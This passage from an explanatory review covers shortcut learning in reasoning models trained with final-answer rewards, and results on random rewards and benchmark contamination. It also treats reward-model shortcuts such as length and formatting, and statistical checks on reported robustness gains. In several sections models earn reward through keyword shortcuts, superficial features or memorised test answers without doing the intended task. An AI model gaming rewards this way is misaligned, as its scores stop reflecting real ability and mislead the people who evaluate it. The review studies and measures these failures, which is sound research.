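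A shortcut can earn more reward than the intended method while the model is still learning. Suppose a small model gets the right answer 30% of the time when it works out the operation, because it often makes mistakes along the way, and the keyword rule is always right on aligned problems and always wrong on conflicting ones. When 90% of the problems are aligned, the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time. Balancing the two kinds of problem reduces this to 50%, which is still better than 30%. The intended method earns more on average only if conflicting problems carry more than 70% of the total weight. Supervised training on worked solutions has less of this problem, because the solutions show the intended steps even when the model cannot yet carry them out.

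### Why more data may not help

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, give a theoretical account of such failures, which they presented at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They split each problem into a shortcut feature $S$, such as a keyword, and a causal feature $C$, the logic that determines the answer. Their argument rests on two assumptions:

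- On the training data, once $S$ is known, $C$ adds nothing to the prediction of the reward.
- $S$ is much easier to learn than $C$.

Under these conditions, a model can earn the full training reward by encoding only the shortcut, and they argue that training will favour that solution because it is easier to reach. They then bound the error of such a model on new problems:

$$\text{error} \geq (1 - \eta)\,\delta$$

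Here $\eta$, which they call semantic coverage, is the share of problem types on which the shortcut holds, and $\delta$ is the minimum loss on the others. If "altogether" points to the right operation in half of the new problem types and the model is always wrong on the rest, the error rate is at least 50%. The bound does not depend on the number of training problems, so adding more of the same kind would not lower it.

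The result is narrower than it sounds because the proof of the bound assumes that the model predicts from the shortcut alone. It shows how badly such a model does, but whether training produces one depends on the two assumptions. The first assumption also rules out training sets with useful counterexamples. If 10% of the problems conflict with the shortcut, for example, the logic predicts the reward better than the keyword does. More data of the same kind would increase the number of conflicting problems, from 100 in a set of 1,000 to 10,000 in a set of 100,000, and these would be harder for the model to memorise.

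Chen and colleagues also argue that rewarding each step removes the shortcut, if the shortcut cannot produce valid steps. A step checker would reject "3 + 6 = 9" for the van problem. But for the marble problem, the keyword rule produces "3 + 5 = 8", which is a valid step. Step-level rewards should therefore work well against a model that guesses the answer and invents the working, and less well against one that picks the operation from a keyword. The keyword model still needs conflicting problems in its training set.

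Their experiment tests a different habit. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 472 MATH problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication, and a response counted as correct only if it followed the new rule. The table compares models trained with final-answer rewards and with step-level rewards:

| Model | Final-answer rewards, ordinary rules | Final-answer rewards, altered rules | Step rewards, ordinary rules | Step rewards, altered rules |
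|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Step rewards added 15 to 30 points under the altered rules and less than 2 under the ordinary ones, so a general improvement in mathematics probably does not explain the gain. But the paper gives few details of the training data, and if the models trained with step rewards had practised following rules stated in the prompt, that alone could explain much of it. The experiment also does not vary the amount of training data, so it does not test the claim about more data.

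### Random rewards that raised scores

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Random rewards don't depend on the answer, so they contain no information about which attempts were right. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, a limit on how far each update can change a token's probability, which they said amplifies the model's existing tendency to reason in code.

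Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model's training data included MATH-500. When they gave the model the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model reproduced the rest of none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

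They then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Inverted rewards, which are given only for wrong answers, quickly damaged the model's ability.

Part of the MATH-500 gain also came from the prompt format. The official chat template considerably lowers the untrained model's score, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to the score it already got without the template.

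Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause and that their arithmetic test rules out the alternative explanation, a strong general ability in mathematics. The evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500 is convincing. The second conclusion is less secure, because the arithmetic problems are not just new to the model. They also require evaluating a long expression to many decimal places, which is a different task from solving a competition problem. Random rewards might strengthen habits that help with competition problems but not with arithmetic.

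Later papers disagree about how much contamination explains:

- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports it. The paper examines the inside of a Qwen model trained with faulty rewards and argues that the training activates memorised answers. On LiveMathBench the gains were marginal, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that the model had learned to format its answers better.
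- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the contamination found so far affects test sets such as MATH-500, not the problems used for training. In its account, training with clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are, and does not draw useful information from the rewards. The paper also notes that experiments have differed in their training problems, response lengths and learning rates.
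- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports experiments on OLMo-2. Two versions of the model trained on identical attempts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. Training on random tokens also had sharply different results depending on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied them. The paper concludes that random rewards can make an ability more usable if the model already has it and the input calls it up.

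*Checking the Checkers* also describes an explanation based on model strength. The argument for it is that clipping introduces too small a bias to carry a signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. The paper leaves the question open because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping. It does report agreement that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. This problem also affects the Group DRO results, since MATH-500 and several of the other tests are older than the Qwen3 models. Wu and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5, so their figures do not show how much Qwen3 has memorised. A run with random bin weights would still help show whether the choice of weights matters.

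### Downweighting unstable preference pairs

When no program can check the answer, developers often use a reward model trained on pairs of responses, and that model can learn shortcuts too. It may give a higher score to the longer or better formatted response because people tended to prefer such responses in the training data. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of pairs whose ranking depends on such features.

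For each pair, the margin $m$ is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and ordinary training minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. DynaCF prepares edited copies of the preferred response, using rules that change formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases but keep the content. During training it scores these copies with the current reward model and computes

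$$s = \text{average change in } m + \mu_{\text{flip}} \times \text{share of edits that reverse the ranking}$$

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Suppose a pair has a margin of 1.0, and two edits change it to 0.7 and −0.1. The average change is 0.7, and one of the two edits reverses the ranking. If $\mu_{\text{flip}}$ is 0.2, then $s$ is 0.8 and the pair's weight falls to 0.2. The edited copies are used only to set the weight, not for training.

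Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better response:

| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
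| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 71.0% | 74.2% |

Scores improve most on the hard comparisons, where superficial features are a poor guide to quality, and hardly change on the easy ones, as one would expect if the models relied less on shortcuts. However, the smaller model went only from below chance to chance on the hard comparisons, where guessing between two responses would score 50%. The gains in mathematics were under 2 points.

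The weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. If an edit lowers a margin from 6 to 5, the average change is 1 and the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1, even though the preferred response still scores much higher. If an edit moves a margin from 0.1 to −0.1, the ranking reverses but the pair keeps a weight of 0.6 with the same $\mu_{\text{flip}}$. Unless the program rescales the rewards, DynaCF could downweight confident, stable pairs more than fragile ones.

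The reward model's accuracy depended on when the scores were computed. When Liu and colleagues computed them once, before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and updating them frequently gave up to 73.1%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits should expose, so its scores can discount useful pairs and miss harmful ones. Liu and colleagues did not use these reward models to train a language model, so it is not known whether the gains would carry over to its reasoning.

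## Judging whether a reported gain is real

A method can raise a model's score on a shifted test without making the model rely less on a shortcut. The method may have had more information or more tuning than the methods it was compared with, the difference may be due to chance, or the model may have improved overall. A close reading of the paper is enough to check for unequal information or tuning. Checking for chance or overall improvement requires results for individual questions or new experiments.

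### 1. Same information for every method

Group labels, trusted examples and a validation set that resembles the test set all contain information about the shift. If only the new method uses them, the comparison measures the combined effect of the method and the extra information. For example, none of the baselines compared with SART trained on its 500 trusted examples.

The validation set is easy to overlook, even for methods such as JTT that train without group labels. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much group labels in that set are worth, averaging worst-group accuracy over four tasks:

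| Settings chosen with | Ordinary training | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels in the validation set | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| No group labels | 57.9% | 54.4% |

Each row is a fair comparison, and the two methods are close in both. If JTT had used the labels and the other method had not, JTT would have appeared to lead by 16.2 points.

Class labels can sometimes replace group labels when deciding when to stop training. *Change is Hard* compared stopping rules that don't need group labels. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class peaked reduced this gap to 1.8 points. For word problems, the classes could be the operations. But this rule helps only if the shortcut hurts one class more than another. In the earlier "altogether" example, the shortcut fails on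 50 additions and 50 multiplications, so accuracy by operation would not reveal it.

### 2. Equal tuning, without the shifted test

Trying many settings and reporting the best score can produce a gain by luck. Suppose a method has 80 possible settings, and the model's true accuracy on conflicting problems is 50% with every one of them. On a test of 500 problems, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 80 scores would be about 55.4% on average, while a baseline run once would average 50%. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the models answer the same questions and their errors are therefore correlated. Scoring the chosen model on fresh problems removes the inflation. Cao and colleagues tried 80 settings for SART and do not state how many they tried for its competitors.

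Tuning on the shifted test also inflates results, even on fresh problems from the same test, because it reveals which settings suit that particular shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured this effect on image tasks with data from several sources, or domains. They hid one domain for testing and trained on the others. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times.

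One of the methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every training domain. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label differs between domains, its advantage depended on how they chose the settings:

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
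| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 |
| One whole training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | +2.1 |
| Examples from the hidden test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | +11.7 |

In the last row, both methods had the same access to the test domain, so the comparison is fair, but neither score shows what to expect when the shift is unknown. IRM probably gained more because it has a setting for how strongly to enforce its constraint, and the right strength can be found using the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers should clearly label any result tuned on the test domain.

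With equal tuning, none of the eight specialised methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average across the seven tasks, however the settings were chosen. JTT's average lead over ordinary training also fell from about 16 points in the original paper to 0.6 when Idrissi and colleagues tuned both methods equally.

Some gains remain when every method is tried with the same number of settings. *Change is Hard* tested 20 methods with 16 settings each on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, without group labels. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for JTT, 52.9% for Learning from Failure and 66.2% for retraining the last layer on balanced data.

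*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) finds that well-tuned ordinary training can match or beat specialised methods for reducing bias in image and vision-language models. However, its main comparison uses different rules to select the ordinary models and the rest, so it is not fully equal either.

### 3. Chance in the choice of questions

A test contains a sample of all the questions that it could have asked. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

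$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval is plus or minus 4.4. For the difference between two such scores from separate tests, the interval widens to plus or minus 6.2.

Humane and colleagues report 81.1% on GSM8K for their combined influence rule and 78.4% for random pruning. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of this 2.7-point difference is about 1.6 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 5.8 points and includes zero, so by this test the gain could be chance.

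But this calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. Both models answered the same ones, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. A paired test uses the difference on each question instead. If the new model gains $G$ questions that the old one missed and loses $L$ that the old one solved, and $d = (G-L)/n$ is the difference in accuracy, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{(G+L)/n - d^2}{n}}$$

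Suppose a method raises accuracy on 500 conflicting problems from 50% to 54%. An unpaired test gives 1.3 standard errors, whatever happened on the individual questions. The paired result depends on how many answers changed:

| Questions gained | Questions lost | Net gain | Paired standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 4 points | 1.4 points | 2.9 |
| 120 | 100 | 4 points | 3.0 points | 1.4 |

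The changes in the first row mostly go one way, which would be unlikely by chance, while those in the second row go both ways almost equally often.

Papers rarely print results for individual questions, but readers can estimate the paired error from the correlation $r$ between the two models' scores on them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

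With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for the GSM8K comparison falls from 1.6 to 1.1 points, and the gain becomes 2.5 standard errors. Any correlation above about 0.2 would make the gain significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of language models and found that the paired error of a difference is usually about the same as a single model's error, which implies a correlation near 0.5.

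So the gain over random pruning is probably not just luck in which questions were tested. But the 0.6-point gain over Mid-PPL, the best competing method on GSM8K, is only about half a standard error, even when the two methods are compared question by question.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but variants of the same problem are not. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions but only 100 templates. At 80% accuracy, 5,000 independent questions would give a standard error of 0.6 points. If a model always solved either every version of a template or none, the test would in effect have only 100 questions, and the standard error would be 4 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two. Miller gives a correction for related questions. On a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

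Worst-group accuracy can understate how well a model does on its worst group, because the lowest score is partly due to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of eight groups, and the validation set has 50 problems from each. The lowest of the eight scores will average about 72%. With many groups, this makes worst-group accuracy unreliable for choosing settings. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a study of image classifiers, reports that choosing settings by the average of the three worst groups gave better worst-group accuracy at test time. In its most varied experimental setup, even ordinary accuracy was a slightly better guide than the worst group alone.

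### 4. Chance in answering and in training

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. The same model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and by up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40.

The paper describes these figures as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the range between the highest and lowest scores, because random answers to 30 independent questions cannot give a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Later in the paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and 84.9% on the 500 questions of MATH500, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at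 least ten runs on small tests.

Several published gains disappeared when the models were tested over repeated runs. The Open-RS project trained that DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning and reported improvements of 10 to 15% on some tests. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, its three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. The score of a single Open-RS model also varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so both models in a comparison should run on the same equipment, with prompts and sampling settings that suit each of them.

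Averaging several answers per question makes a paired test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that with one answer per question and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. But averaging cannot make up for having too few questions. Ten runs on AIME 2024 reduce the error from randomness in the answers to about 1.5 points, but the score still reflects just 30 problems.

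Scores can vary noticeably between seeds even when each is averaged over several attempts. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% on AIME 2024 with three different seeds, each score averaged over eight attempts per question. The three seeds' averages over four competition tests were much closer, ranging from 34.0% to 35.3%.

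All of these figures come from querying the same trained model again. Retraining the model adds more variation, because random choices such as the order of the examples differ between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of the same fine-tuning recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model, with Greek as the language of reasoning. They scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the paper tested. In the lowest-scoring run, the model failed to give its answer on the requested line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The paper leaves open whether the model's design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, increases the variation.

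If training runs have a standard deviation $s$ and each method has $k$ runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{training}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

The three Greek runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If two methods both varied this much, the standard error of the difference between them would be 6.2 points with one run per method and 3.6 with three. Each method would need 17 runs for a 3-point gain to reach 1.96 standard errors. A standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate, though, and many recipes are probably more stable.

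Humane and colleagues trained each version once, so $s$, the standard deviation in score between training runs, can't be estimated from their results. If $s$ were only 1 point, training variation would contribute a standard error of 1.4 points to the difference between two models. Combining this in quadrature with the 1.1 from the paired test would give 1.8, and the gain over random pruning would fall from 2.5 standard errors to 1.5. Testing the same two models on more questions would not reduce the 1.4.

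### 5. A better model or a more robust one

A method can raise accuracy under shift simply by making the model better at the task. Effective robustness separates this from a reduced dependence on the training distribution:

$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{shift}} - \beta(A_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here $A_{\text{shift}}$ and $A_{\text{ordinary}}$ are the model's accuracies on the shifted and ordinary tests. The function $\beta$, fitted to models trained without the method, predicts $A_{\text{shift}}$ from $A_{\text{ordinary}}$. The two accuracies often rise together along a nearly straight line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". *Change is Hard* finds a similar line between worst-group accuracy and accuracy on data with balanced groups.

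Suppose that ordinary models scoring 80% on the ordinary test score 60% under shift, those scoring 85% score 66%, and those scoring 90% score 72%. Each extra point on the ordinary test then predicts 1.2 more points under shift.

| Model | Ordinary test | Under shift | Predicted under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Method A | 85% | 66% | 66% | 0 |
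| Method B | 80% | 66% | 60% | +6 |
| Method C | 75% | 57% | 54% | +3 |

Methods A and B both gain 6 points under shift. Method A's gain is exactly what the line predicts for a model that scores 85% on the ordinary test, so more ordinary data or a larger model could have produced the same gain. Method B changed how the model handles the shift. Method C has positive effective robustness but is worse than the baseline on both tests, so this measure should accompany the two accuracies.

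The results of Hochlehnert and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. They suggest that some models trained with reinforcement learning had overfitted to AIME 2024, because their gains there did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. Their two DeepSeek starting models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, scored 28.7% and 52.3% on the 2024 test and 22.3% and 39.0% on the 2025 test. On a line through those two points, each extra point on the older test predicts 0.71 on the newer one:

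| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Predicted AIME 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 24.6% | −0.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 27.7% | −0.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 28.2% | +2.1 |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 23.7% | −15.9 |

II-Thought and FastCuRL did about as well on the newer test as expected from the line, so their smaller gains there are weak evidence of overfitting. LIMR, however, gained 10 points on the 2024 test but lost 0.9 on the 2025 test, and its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was already 7.9 points below the line. Because the line is fitted to only two data points and each test has only 30 questions, only LIMR's result is large enough to stand out.

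Contamination can also distort the prediction. If a model has memorised part of the ordinary test, its score there is inflated, so the predicted score under shift is too high and the model looks less robust than it is.

### 6. Results beyond the intended case

Most methods assume a particular kind of shift, so a good test includes one that the method was not designed for. *Change is Hard* separated the part of a network that computes features from the part that uses them to choose an answer, and rebalanced the training data for each part in turn. These are the changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ordinary training:

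| Main problem in the data | Rebalanced features | Rebalanced final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A cue correlates with the answer | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some answers are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some attributes are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some attributes are missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Someone who tested only the first two kinds of shift would conclude that rebalancing the classifier makes models robust. For word problems, a similar check would be to train on data balanced for "altogether" and then test on longer problems or unfamiliar wording.

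A test without the shortcut shows how much accuracy the method loses. Suppose a method raises accuracy on conflicting problems from 70% to 85% but lowers it from 95% to 92% on all other problems. If a share $q$ of real problems are conflicting, the method helps overall only when $15q > 3(1-q)$, or $q > 1/6$. Experimenters can also apply the method to training data that never had the shortcut. Any consistent loss of accuracy then has no offsetting benefit, because there was no shortcut to correct.

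A model can improve in worst-group accuracy but get worse by other measures. *Change is Hard* finds that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower precision in their worst class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 online comments are toxic. One model flags 60 of the toxic comments and 40 harmless ones, and a second flags 90 toxic comments and 210 harmless ones. Accuracy on the worse class is 60% for the first model (on toxic comments) and 77% for the second (on harmless comments). But the share of flagged comments that are toxic, which is the precision for that class, is 60% for the first model and only 30% for the second.

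Synthetic tests show clearly whether a method can remove a known cue, but a gain there may not carry over to natural data. IRM's 11.7-point lead came from the artificially coloured digits. IRM averaged 2.1 points less than ordinary training on the five natural image tasks in the same study, with the settings again chosen on the test domain.

More recent evidence from language models suggests that the gain depends on how much the model already relied on the cue. On biographies, Matton and colleagues' method of averaging over edited questions helped greatly when fine-tuning had taught the models to link gender with job, but only slightly otherwise. On mathematical solutions, where the models already tended to agree with the user, it helped greatly whether or not fine-tuning had taught them to rely on the cue.

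Direct evidence for methods that change the training data for reasoning is still scarce. The SART experiments and the main GSM-DC training experiments used only generated problems, so they don't show whether the gains would hold on problems written by people.

A real improvement can also be hard to detect on a natural test. Suppose "altogether" appears in 5% of the problems and misleads the model in half of those. Raising accuracy on the misleading half by 60 points would raise overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, too little to detect reliably with 500 questions. Testers would need to collect many natural problems in which the cue fails and report accuracy on them separately.

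Finally, results can change with model size. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning recipe called SimpleRL-Zoo on Qwen2.5 base models. At 7 billion parameters, the trained model scored 77.9% on MATH500, about the same as Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which scored 77.1%. At 1.5 billion, it scored 12.0%, compared with 57.5% for the instruction-tuned version. Cao and colleagues report SART's scores only for a 3.2-million-parameter network, so its lead could shrink or disappear in a larger model.
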